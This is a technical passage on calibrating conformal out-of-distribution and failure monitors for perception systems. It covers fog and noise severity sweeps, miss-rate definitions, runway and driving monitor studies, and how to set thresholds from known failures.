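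Schmidt and colleagues tested one of their density scores on street images with three levels of artificial fog, each twice as dense as the one before. They do not define FPR95, but their results suggest they use the second meaning. Under the first, a single cut-off would apply to all the fog, and the overall FPR95 would be the average of the three levels, about 45%, rather than the 64% they report. Their overall AUROC of about 85% does equal the average of the three levels, but it does not describe any of them well.

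In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) varied the severity of a fault in a task without images. A trained controller lands a simulated spacecraft using eight numbers that describe its position, speed, tilt and leg contact. A third of the way through each faulty run, the fault starts to exaggerate every movement, by 15% at severity 0.1 and by 120% at severity 0.8. The nonconformity score is the error of a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the controller's action. Mittag and colleagues compared scores under the fault with scores at the same moments of fault-free runs, and used the second meaning of FPR95.

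The table converts both sweeps to p-values.

| Sweep | Severity | AUROC | Average p-value | ε needed to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog on street images | 0.005 | 67.8% | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| | 0.01 | 87.2% | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| | 0.02 | 98.5% | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| Exaggerated movement of a lander | 0.1 | 60.8% | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| | 0.2 | 71.4% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| | 0.4 | 82.6% | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| | 0.6 | 88.2% | 0.12 | 0.29 |
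| | 0.8 | 92.7% | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The p-values fall steadily in both sweeps, but detection becomes reliable only when the corruption is severe. In medium fog, the AUROC is 87%, but catching 95% of the foggy images would mean stopping for 45% of the clear ones. Only the densest fog brings the necessary ε down to a level that might be tolerable in a vehicle.

The normal-curve model describes the fog sweep fairly well. The three AUROC figures correspond to shifts of about 0.65, 1.6 and 3.1, so doubling the fog roughly doubles the shift. From these shifts, the model predicts that catching 95% of foggy inputs would require an ε of 0.84, 0.52 and 0.08, close to the measured values. It also gives estimates of detection rates that Schmidt and colleagues do not report. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 would lift the detection rate from about 5% to 16% in light fog, from 24% to 48% in medium fog and from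 77% to 92% in dense fog. The same calculation fails for the lander, where it predicts a necessary ε of 0.34 at severity 0.8, twice the measured value, so the model can't replace measured scores.

The lander results also show that a strict threshold can delay alarms even when the score separates normal from faulty data well. Mittag and colleagues set this detector's threshold at the highest score from a held-out set of normal data, which corresponds to the lowest ε at which a conformal monitor can raise an alarm. Although the detector's AUROC was 92.7%, its first alarm came an average of 297 steps after the fault, in runs with only 334 steps left when the fault occurred.

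Schmidt and colleagues ran two finer sweeps, one with 50 strengths of Gaussian noise and one with white boxes that imitate dead pixels. The rank correlation between severity and AUROC, which is 1 if every increase in severity raises the AUROC, was 0.99 for the noise and nearly 1 for the boxes. Ordinary correlation, which is 1 only for a straight line, was 0.71 for the noise and 0.91 for the boxes, so AUROC almost always rose with severity, but not in a straight line. The boxes covered between 0.7% and 11.9% of the image. They left out smaller boxes because the detector could not find them reliably, and larger ones because it found them all, so the rank correlation for the boxes describes only the range of sizes where detection changes.

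### The same fog under different scores

How fast p-values fall depends on the score as much as on the weather. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used large vision networks trained by other groups to extract features from street images, then fitted density models to the features of normal images. They use the first meaning of FPR95, so subtracting it from 100% gives the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

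| Vision network | Density model | Light fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | Normalizing flow | 64% | 100% |
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | Gaussian mixture | 21% | 83% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | Normalizing flow | 52% | 90% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | Gaussian mixture | 8% | 16% |

A Gaussian mixture describes the normal features as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, while a normalizing flow is a neural network that can learn more irregular shapes. On the same Grounding DINO features, the flow detected three times as many lightly foggy images as the mixture. With DINOv2 features and a mixture, the detection rate reached only 16% even in heavy fog, so no sensible ε would make that monitor reliable in fog.

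How far p-values fall also depends on the scenes. Schmidt and colleagues added their three fog levels to Lost and Found, a collection of street images with obstacles on the road. Their density score reached AUROCs of 60.5%, 70.3% and 88.2%, compared with 67.8%, 87.2% and 98.5% on the ordinary street images. The average p-value in the densest fog was therefore about 0.12 on Lost and Found and 0.015 on the ordinary images. A sweep on one collection of roads can overstate the detection rate on another, even if the fog program and its settings are identical.

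Detection can also get worse as corruption becomes more severe if the monitor is designed to detect something other than corruption. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested an alarm for unsafe events in a driving model. As pixel noise grew from its mildest to its strongest setting, the alarm's AUROC fell from 87% to 68%, the share of unsafe events it caught fell from 79% to 63%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 27%. Whether the perception model fails at a given severity is therefore a separate question from whether the image looks unusual.

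No single threshold gives the same detection rate at every severity. Engineers could set a separate threshold for each severity, but *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), a study of monitors for surgical images, found that this caused more false alarms while evening out the misses.

### The floor at 1/(n + 1)

With 99 calibration images, p-values cannot fall below 0.01, even at μ = 3, where the normal-curve model with unlimited calibration data gives a median of 0.0013. The highest of 99 clean scores is typically about 2.5, and every image that scores above the highest clean score gets a p-value of 0.01. This happens to roughly 70% of the images at μ = 3 and 94% of those at μ = 4.

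The floor matters if the system is meant to slow down in bad fog and stop in worse fog, because the p-value can't rank the two once both reach the floor. Collecting 999 calibration images lowers the floor to 0.001, but this postpones the problem by less than one standard deviation in the illustration. Past the floor, the raw score may still distinguish severe cases, and the monitor can record it without extra computation.

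### Corruptions that barely move the score

Some faults leave each input looking normal. In one test by Mittag and colleagues, the monitor receives the lander's state from up to ten steps earlier. The lander really passed through each of these delayed states, so a score computed from one state at a time has nothing unusual to detect. The best of eight detectors, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action, had an AUROC of only 70%. To catch 95% of the delayed states, it would have to raise an alarm on 85% of the normal ones.

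A score can also fail to detect a corruption that is obvious to people. Keser and colleagues tested the energy score, which is computed from a network's raw outputs, on street images in heavy fog. Its AUROC was 49%, and at a threshold that flagged 5% of clear images, it flagged only 1% of foggy ones. Fog could cause this by narrowing the spread of the scores without moving their centre, so that fewer of them reach the alarm threshold.

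When clean and corrupted scores have the same distribution, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increases both the detection rate and the false alarm rate by four percentage points. The remedy is to use a different score. GradNorm, which is computed from the network's gradients, detected 94% of the images under the same heavy fog.

### Corruptions that make an input look more normal

Sometimes the score moves in the wrong direction as corruption gets worse. Aher tested a network that predicts a camera health index between 0 and 1 from video, but did not train an OOD monitor or compute p-values. Aher calculated the true index from the severity applied, so it falls at every level, but the predicted index fell steadily for only six of the 12 corruptions.

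| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | 0.353 | 0.208 | 0.059 |
| Fog | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| Defocus blur | 0.380 | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Low light | 0.426 | 0.460 | 0.171 |
| Sensor noise | 0.388 | 0.522 | 0.457 |

Clean clips had an average predicted index of 0.380, so the network rated clips with sensor noise as healthier than clean ones at all three levels. A monitor that treated low predicted health as unusual would give most noisy clips larger p-values than typical clean clips. Foggy clips had an index near zero from the first level, which leaves little room to separate mild fog from severe. The network also rated two clean night-time clips at 0.149 and 0.181, below many corrupted clips. Each average comes from only ten clips, so small differences such as the one for defocus blur could be due to chance, but the rise from 0.388 to 0.522 for sensor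 noise is large.

Blur can have a similar effect on an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The autoencoder's short code tends to keep broad shapes and lose fine texture. Suppose it rebuilds the shapes perfectly and loses all the texture, so the squared error comes entirely from the missing texture. A blur that halves the strength of the texture then cuts the squared error to a quarter. The blurred image scores lower than the sharp original, and its p-value moves toward 1. Real autoencoders don't separate shapes from texture this cleanly, but Mittag and colleagues also warn that they can reconstruct some OOD inputs with low error.

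A two-sided p-value catches scores that are unusually low as well as unusually high. The monitor computes the ordinary p-value, $p_{\text{high}}$, and a second one that counts calibration scores at or below the new score:

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at most as large as the new score}}{n + 1}.$$

It then doubles the smaller of the two, with a maximum of 1:

$$p_{\text{two}} = \min\big(1,\; 2\min(p_{\text{high}}, p_{\text{low}})\big).$$

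An alarm at $p_{\text{two}} \le \varepsilon$ means that at least one of the two p-values is at most ε/2. For a normal input, each p-value has at most an ε/2 chance of being that small, so the probability of a false alarm is at most ε.

A two-sided test is worse than a one-sided test at detecting corruptions that raise the score, because only half of ε applies to high scores. In the normal-curve model at ε = 0.05, the upper alarm threshold rises from 1.645 to 1.96.

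| Shift μ | One-sided detection rate | Two-sided detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01% | 52% |
| 1 | 26% | 17% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% |
| 3 | 91% | 85% |

The smallest possible p-value also doubles to 2/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.01 needs 199 calibration inputs instead of 99. Engineers who expect mostly upward shifts can divide ε unevenly. With 0.04 for high scores and 0.01 for low scores, the model's detection rate is 60% at μ = 2 and 37% at μ = −2.

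A two-sided p-value cannot detect two corruptions whose effects on the score cancel out. Each *DRIVE-C* clip has only one corruption, but Aher points out that real corruptions often occur together, such as low light with motion blur. If blur lowers a reconstruction error and noise raises it, an image with both may score near the middle of the clean range and raise no alarm.

This is less likely with several simple scores, each with its own two-ended range. Dario and colleagues built such a monitor, without conformal p-values, for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It flags the image if any of the four falls outside the range learned from training images, after cutting off a small share, such as 1%, at the extremes. Blur removes edges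 and noise adds them, so a two-ended range can catch either one, and a combination that leaves the edges unchanged may still alter the entropy. But the extra checks add false alarms. If 1% of normal images fall beyond each end of each range, up to 8% could raise an alarm.

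## Which degraded inputs should count as misses

The miss rate of an OOD monitor depends on whether it should raise an alarm for every corrupted input or only for those on which perception fails. If the monitor raises no alarm on a foggy frame and the distance estimate is still accurate, that is a miss under the first definition but correct under the second.

Suppose a braking system records 1,000 foggy frames, and its distance estimate is dangerously wrong on 200 of them. At the chosen threshold, the monitor raises 300 alarms.

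| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception fails | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Perception works | 110 | 690 | 800 |
| All foggy frames | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The monitor's miss rate is 70% if every foggy frame should raise an alarm, but 5% if only perception failures should. A designer who relied on the 70% figure would raise ε and accept more false alarms on clear days, mostly to catch frames that the braking system already handles.

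Conversely, a monitor that flags 900 of the frames but only 120 of the failures has a miss rate of 10% by the first definition and 40% by the second. This could happen if most of its alarms come from dense fog on empty roads, while the failures come from thin mist that hides a distant car.

The definition also changes which alarms are false. In the table, the 110 alarms on frames with good distance estimates are correct under the first definition and false under the second. The second definition therefore gives a false-alarm rate of about 14% among frames with good estimates. The conformal guarantee doesn't limit this rate, because foggy frames are not exchangeable with a calibration set of clear ones.

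### The case against judging by corruption

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real task is to catch the model's errors and that OOD detection is a poor substitute. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it gives the right answer:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where Ω(x) is the true answer for input x. An input outside this set is out of model scope. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes, but an image's OOD status depends only on the training data.

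One of their objections is that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. They brightened small photographs and gave them to a classifier that was right on 93.7% of the originals. Its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose from 2 to 4. Treating every image at factor 2 as OOD would mean rejecting the 80.4% that the classifier still gets right.

These accuracies also show how well a perfect OOD detector could do. Suppose a test set is half original and half brightened photographs, and the detector flags exactly the brightened ones.

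| Brightness factor | Share of classifier errors caught | Share of alarms on correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | 91% | 38% |

OOD detection becomes a better substitute for error detection as the corruption gets worse. The errors it misses are all on original photographs, which a perfect OOD detector by definition never flags.

Guérin and colleagues ran this test on 27 pairs of normal and altered image sets, with two networks for each pair. The alterations included unfamiliar objects, effects such as blur, and small changes designed to fool the network. On unfamiliar objects, where every answer is wrong, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases. It missed a larger share with the other alterations. These shares depend on the mix of images, and a vehicle that mostly meets normal conditions would make a larger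 share of its errors in those conditions.

They also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed with the definition. The Outside-the-Box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching altered images. A team that chooses a monitor by its OOD benchmark results could therefore pick the wrong one.

Fitting Outside-the-Box only to training images that the network classified correctly raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. A conformal monitor can likewise leave out calibration images on which perception fails. Under exchangeability, ε then limits the false-alarm rate among normal images that perception handles correctly. Engineers have to choose which images to leave out by their perception error, not by their score.

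### The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs

An input monitor that ignores the model's errors can still catch conditions that nobody tested. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that engineers can develop such a monitor separately from the network, but that it has little basis for predicting whether the network will fail on a particular image. They consider input monitors effective if the operating conditions are clearly defined and the network is reliably free of errors within them. Nearly all failures then occur on unfamiliar inputs, and the two definitions of a miss become nearly the same.

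Tuning a threshold on known failures can make it worse if those failures are unrelated to the threat the monitor faces. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied 24 image-classifier monitors and nine kinds of threat. They tuned each threshold to separate correct from incorrect predictions, using normal images alone or together with various threats, then tested it on one target threat. Thresholds tuned on normal images and the target threat did best. Adding the eight unrelated threats made them worse, and when those eight were included, adding the target threat no longer helped. For an unknown threat, they recommend tuning on normal data alone.

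Examples of failure therefore improve the threshold mainly for degradations that engineers can identify in advance. For other degradations, rejecting unfamiliar inputs is a defensible precaution, because a network's good results in tested conditions are weak evidence that it will work in untested ones. This precaution causes more false alarms when harmless but unfamiliar inputs are common.

### Three monitors for runway detection

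Dario and colleagues measured that price for their runway-finding network. They combined three kinds of monitor:

- The operating-conditions monitor ignores the image and checks whether the aircraft's position and tilt are within the limits for a normal approach.
- The OOD monitor checks that the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges are within their usual ranges.
- The model-scope monitor checks values from the network's last layer before the output. It compares them with boxes drawn around the values that accompanied correct detections in training.

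They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. An image counted as a perception failure if the network missed the runway or marked one in the wrong place. Under their strict standard, the predicted and true boxes had to share at least 70% of the area they covered together.

The study uses three measures from an earlier paper, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplified form that Dario and colleagues apply, each is a share of all test images:

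- Safety gain is the share on which perception fails and the monitor raises an alarm.
- Residual hazard is the share on which perception fails and the monitor stays silent.
- Availability cost is the share on which perception works but the monitor raises an alarm.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the failure rate without a monitor, so dividing safety gain by that sum gives the share of perception failures that the monitor detects. The results on uncorrupted images were as follows.

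| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The OOD monitor flagged 20% of the failures and 19% of the images the network got right, so its alarms barely distinguished failures from correct results. The model-scope monitor flagged 20% of the failures and 8% of the correct results. Together, the three monitors flagged nearly half the failures and 39% of the correct results.

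Dario and colleagues then applied five corruptions at three severity levels to all 2,212 images. The next table, calculated from their results, shows the share of failures and the share of correct results that each monitor flagged.

| Corruption and level | Perception failures | OOD: failures flagged | OOD: correct results flagged | Model scope: failures flagged | Model scope: correct results flagged |
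|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 28% | 85% | 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Brightness 2 | 45% | 99% | 98% | 28% | 16% |
| Brightness 3 | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Defocus blur 1 | 25% | 30% | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Defocus blur 2 | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Defocus blur 3 | 62% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Fog 1 | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Fog 2 | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
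| Fog 3 | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted blur 1 | 27% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Frosted blur 2 | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Frosted blur 3 | 41% | 70% | 73% | 20% | 18% |
| Gaussian noise 1 | 32% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Gaussian noise 2 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 37% |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

At any one corruption level, the OOD monitor flagged failures and correct results at nearly the same rate. It caught most failures under strong corruption because it flagged almost every image. In the densest fog, about 70% of its alarms were on images in which the network had located the runway correctly.

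The model-scope monitor distinguished failures from correct results fairly well in fog, but under heavy noise it flagged correct results far more often than failures. One likely reason is that it checks only runways that the network has detected, so it has nothing to check if noise prevents the network from detecting any. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the features on which correct predictions rely.

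Dario and colleagues defend the OOD monitor's many rejections as a precaution and consider them acceptable because such input corruptions are rare. But rarity matters less when a corruption persists, since fog on a few days a year can still shut a system down for a whole morning. Dario and colleagues also conclude that availability with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical use.

### What availability cost adds to a false-alarm rate

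The false-alarm rate covers only normal inputs. Availability cost also counts corrupted inputs that perception handles correctly, so it depends on how often perception is correct. Under Gaussian noise, the OOD monitor flagged nearly every image at all three levels, but its availability cost fell from 68% to 40% and then 18% because the network was right less often. Stopping in heavy noise loses little, since most of the rejected outputs are wrong.

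Availability cost depends on the mix of test images, so a figure of 67% in dense fog does not mean that an aircraft would lose 67% of its landings over a year.

As originally defined, availability cost also includes what happens after the alarm. Guerin and colleagues tested this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vehicles. The car brakes if its detector finds a pedestrian in its path, and a monitor also stops it if the image has too little contrast or the detections are inconsistent from frame to frame. They ran the scene 53 times, for 220 frames each, with various image faults.

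The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors when evaluated frame by frame, with a 6.5% loss of availability. Over whole runs, however, it prevented only half of the accidents, which occurred in 15% of the runs, and reduced driving time by 80%. One alarm ended the run, so a false alarm in an early frame eliminated all the driving that would have followed. A real car could start again, but the experiment shows why a false-alarm rate that is tolerable per frame may be intolerable per journey. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a driving monitor and likewise treats unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability.

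### An alarm based on the model's own explanations

A signal from inside the model can become less reliable as the model fails. *Lost in Fog* tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that predicts the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation, such as slowing for a vehicle ahead. It ran the model on 1,996 driving scenes with and without sensor corruption. It counted any change in the explanation as an alarm, and a shift of more than 5 metres in the predicted path as an unsafe event.

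| Noise level | Unsafe events | Detection rate if every noisy scene counts | Detection rate if only unsafe events count | Alarms on other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 18% | 79% | 4% |
| 30 | 49% | 35% | 60% | 11% |
| 50 | 61% | 45% | 62% | 19% |
| 70 | 71% | 53% | 63% | 27% |

The alarm improves steadily with noise by the first definition and gets worse by the second. Nearly all of the drop occurs between the two lowest noise levels. Fog had a similar effect. The alarm detected 77% of unsafe events in light fog and 60% in heavy fog. The study suggests that the worst cases occur because the part of the model that writes text falls back on common phrases when the image is poor. It then produces fluent explanations of a clear road while the predicted path goes wrong.

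A conformal p-value computed from the image alone does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on the driving model. With a suitable score, heavier noise lowers the p-value whether or not the model's explanation changes. But the p-value is of little help in identifying which noisy scenes the model can still handle. This supports the order Dario and colleagues recommend, in which an input monitor removes clearly corrupted images before a model-scope monitor checks the rest.

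The alarm needs a clean copy of each corrupted scene for comparison, which a car on the road would not have. The definition of an unsafe event is also debatable. The 5-metre tolerance is a combined distance over 64 predicted points, or a typical shift of about 0.6 metres per point, and it is measured from the model's own clean prediction. Under the heaviest noise, the average distance from the path the car actually took rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 metres. A looser tolerance would leave fewer unsafe events and could change the detection rate.

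### Predicting safety violations directly

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, propose predicting accidents directly instead of detecting OOD inputs or perception errors. They first changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass in a simulation where a controller balances a pole on a cart. Many settings produced movements that were very unlikely under the training conditions, but the controller still kept the pole upright.

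Their monitor for a small simulated car predicts the car's next five positions, finds the smallest distance to a wall, and subtracts the required safety margin. It raises an alarm if the result is smaller than an allowance for prediction error, which adapts to recent errors. With five of the car's 21 laser distance readings missing, the monitor caught 56% of the safety violations. After the predictor was trained further on cases it had got badly wrong, the monitor caught 94%, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92% to 76%.

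The method assumes that the monitor receives the car's state and the positions of obstacles without error. In a car that locates obstacles by camera, fog corrupts this information. A direct safety monitor could therefore predict that a path is safe based on a wrong distance estimate, so the car would still need a check on its perception.

### Finding the severity at which misses begin to matter

The practical solution is to measure perception error and p-values in the same severity sweep. Engineers first decide how large an error the system can tolerate. They have to choose a limit because, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, a network that predicts a number always has some error. Ferreira and colleagues also cite work on an obstacle detector whose errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances. A braking system might tolerate an error of several metres when an obstacle is 100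 metres away but not when it is 5 metres away.

For each corruption, engineers then find the lowest severity at which too many frames exceed the tolerance. Guérin and colleagues similarly suggest calling a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. The detection rate at or above this lowest severity is the one that matters for choosing ε. Alarms at lower severities add to the alarm burden, and a frame without an alarm at those severities is a miss only if perception fails on it. Detecting such failures requires a different monitor, since the image may look entirely normal.

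To apply this to the runway results, suppose the designer accepts perception failures on up to 30% of images. That would be far too many for a real landing system, but it is a usable limit for a network that fails on 20% of clean images. The failure rate in fog stays within the limit at every tested level, so the many alarms in fog don't count in the OOD monitor's favor. The failure rate exceeds the limit from level 1 for Gaussian noise and from level 2 for brightness, defocus blur and frosted blur. At those levels and above, the monitor flags at least 98% of images with noise, excess brightness or defocus blur, but only 19% with frosted blur at level 2 and 72% at level 3. Its average over all 15 corrupted sets is 76%, which would hide that it misses most images with frosted blur at level 2, where the network fails on 39% of images.

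## Setting the threshold from a limit on missed failures

Engineers who have decided which failures the monitor must catch can calibrate the threshold on examples of them. They collect k inputs on which perception failed, compute each one's conformal p-value against the usual set of normal inputs, and set ε just high enough to catch most of them. If the next failure is exchangeable with those k, the monitor misses it with probability at most α, a limit the engineers choose in advance. This ε also determines the false-alarm rate.

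### Calibrating on known failures

The threshold ε is the j-th largest of the k p-values, where j is α(k + 1) rounded down.

Suppose k = 49 and α = 0.10. Then α(k + 1) = 5, so ε is the fifth largest p-value. If the five largest are 0.41, 0.22, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.06, the engineers set ε = 0.06. The monitor raises an alarm when p ≤ ε, so it misses the four failures with the largest p-values and catches the other 45.

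The proof reuses the ranking argument for false alarms. Add the new failure's p-value to the 49 others, and for each of the 50 let S be the number of p-values in the pool at least as large as its own, including its own. The monitor misses the new failure only if its p-value is above the fifth largest of the other 49. At most four of those can then match or exceed it, so its S is at most 5. No more than five of the 50 can have an S that low, and under exchangeability the new failure is equally likely to be any of the 50. In general,

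$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{j}{k+1} \le \alpha.$$

Ties can only reduce the number of misses.

The threshold ε also estimates the false-alarm rate, so with ε = 0.06, about 6% of normal inputs should raise an alarm. The basic false-alarm guarantee assumes that engineers choose ε without looking at p-values from the same calibration set. This procedure violates that assumption slightly. The calibration-conditional p-values of Bates and colleagues avoid the problem because their guarantee holds for every threshold at once.

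Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrated robot warning systems on unsafe examples in this way. One system warned when a robot gripper was about to fail to pick up an object, using a network's predicted chance of success as the score. With a 5% limit, it missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. With a 10% limit, the false-alarm rate fell to 4%. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate still stayed within the limit, so a useless score can meet a miss limit, just as it can meet a false-alarm limit. However, the system then raised an alarm on 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

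The guarantee depends only on the failures, so it doesn't matter how rare they are in normal operation. Engineers can produce them in a simulator or on a test track. But the failures must not have been used to train the scoring function, and each must come from a separate event. For their driving tests, Luo and colleagues drew one trajectory from each recorded scene.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) applies the same rule to cameras that watch for fire. The target is fire or smoke rather than a perception failure, but the ranks behave identically. At a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5, one public detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and another missed 8.4%. Sandireddy randomly split 4,306 images in half 200 times, calibrated on the fire and smoke images in one half and tested on the other. Average miss rates stayed within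 limits of 10%, 5% and 1% for both detectors and all three ways of converting detections into an image score. False alarms ranged from 1.2% to 3.0% at the 5% limit and from 6.7% to 21.9% at the 1% limit.

### How many failures the rule needs

If α(k + 1) is below 1, then j = 0 and the only safe policy is to raise an alarm on every input. A 10% limit therefore requires at least 9 failures, a 5% limit at least 19, and a 1% limit at least 99. Luo and colleagues recommend about 1.5 times these minimums, or roughly 30 failures for a 5% limit.

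Luo and colleagues prove that a system which compares a new score only with the ranks of k known failures cannot guarantee a miss rate of α with a false-alarm rate below 1 − α(k + 1). With nine known failures and a 5% limit on misses, the lowest possible false-alarm rate is 50%. A system could reach this rate by raising an alarm on a random half of all inputs and setting ε to the largest of the nine p-values for the other half. It would miss one in ten failures in that half, or 5% of all failures.

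Like the false-alarm guarantee, the miss-rate guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 49 independent failures, j = 5 and no ties, an installed monitor's true miss rate follows a Beta(5, 45) distribution. The miss rate averages 10%, but it is above 10% for 45% of possible calibration sets and above 17.7% for 5% of them.

Engineers choose a smaller rank j to limit the installed monitor's own miss rate. Sandireddy describes the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which selects j so that the limit holds with high probability. For 49 failures, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, the binomial formula gives j = 2, so ε rises from the fifth largest p-value to the second largest. In the example, this would raise ε from 0.06 to 0.22 and also increase the false-alarm rate. The minimum numbers of examples at 95% confidence are the same as for false-alarm limits, so a 10% limit needs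 at least 29 failures.

### Failures unlike those collected

The guarantee covers only failures like the ones in the calibration set. If the engineers collected failures only in fog, the monitor may miss more failures than the limit allows when the lens is cracked.

The miss rate can also exceed the limit when the kinds of failure stay the same but their proportions change. Suppose 80% of the collected failures occurred in dense fog and 20% in thin mist, and the monitor misses 2% of the fog failures and 42% of the mist failures. Its overall miss rate is 10%. On a road where half the failures occur in fog and half in mist, the same monitor misses 22%.

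Sandireddy found that, with a 5% miss limit, the two detectors caught more than 99% of images with both fire and smoke, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of those with smoke alone. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the detectors fell short on the images that matter most for early warning.

Failures that look normal are a different problem. Some of Sandireddy's fires were so small or faint that the detector marked nothing, and no useful threshold can separate such an image from an empty landscape. The same problem arises for an OOD monitor when perception errors occur on clear images. Suppose a fifth of the collected failures have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as normal inputs do. The monitor misses a share 1 − ε of them, so its overall miss rate is at least 0.2(1 − ε). Keeping the overall miss rate within 10% requires an ε of at least 0.5, even if the monitor catches every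 other failure.

Dario and colleagues' runway tests suggest that this happens in practice, since their OOD monitor flagged failures on uncorrupted images hardly more often than correct results. Engineers should therefore calibrate ε on failures caused by degradation and give the remaining failures to a monitor that checks the model's output. They have to sort the failures by cause, because dropping those with large p-values would remove the misses that the limit is meant to cover.

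### When the two limits conflict

A requirement may limit both false alarms and misses. The false-alarm limit sets the highest permissible ε, and the miss limit sets the lowest. Both limits can be met only if the lowest ε is no greater than the highest. With a 1% false-alarm limit and a 10% miss limit, at least 90% of failures must have p-values of 0.01 or less.

The shifted-normal model turns this into a condition on the score. If f is the false-alarm limit and m the miss limit, the alarm line must lie at least $\Phi^{-1}(1-f)$ standard deviations above the normal mean and at least $\Phi^{-1}(1-m)$ below the failures' mean. The shift μ between the two means therefore has to satisfy

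$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(1-f) + \Phi^{-1}(1-m).$$

For 1% false alarms and 10% misses, the sum is 2.33 + 1.28, or 3.61 standard deviations.

| Shift μ | False-alarm rate if the monitor misses 10% | Miss rate if false alarms are 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 91% |
| 2 | 24% | 63% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 25% |
| 3.61 | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 5% |

If the shift is below 3.61, no value of ε meets both limits, because changing ε to reduce one error rate raises the other. The densest artificial fog in Schmidt and colleagues' street images corresponded to a shift of about 3.1, so a monitor using their density score could not meet both limits at any of the three fog levels if it had to raise an alarm for every foggy image.

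Collecting more calibration data doesn't reduce the overlap between the two distributions. It only reduces the safety margin needed for small samples. With 49 failures and 95% confidence, for example, the engineers have to use j = 2, for a target average miss rate of 4%. The required shift is then about 4.1, even with unlimited normal data.

A score that separates failures from normal inputs more widely does help, and so does more evidence about each situation. Two sensors with independent scores, each shifted by 2.6, give a combined shift of 3.68 when the monitor adds the scores, which is just enough. Averaging over independent images works the same way, with four images being enough if each has a shift of 2, and 14 if each has a shift of 1. Successive video frames share much of their error, so a camera would need more of them.

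*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a calibration procedure that reports such conflicts. The paper's monitor watches a robot whose control network turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At every step, the monitor computes a failure score from the network's internal values and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes by the time the robot's mistake becomes apparent.

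The procedure tries 181 thresholds. For each one, it counts the false alarms on successful calibration runs and the late or absent alarms on failed ones. It then uses binomial tests to check whether both counts are low enough to support the two limits with 90% confidence overall. If no threshold passes both tests, the procedure returns none.

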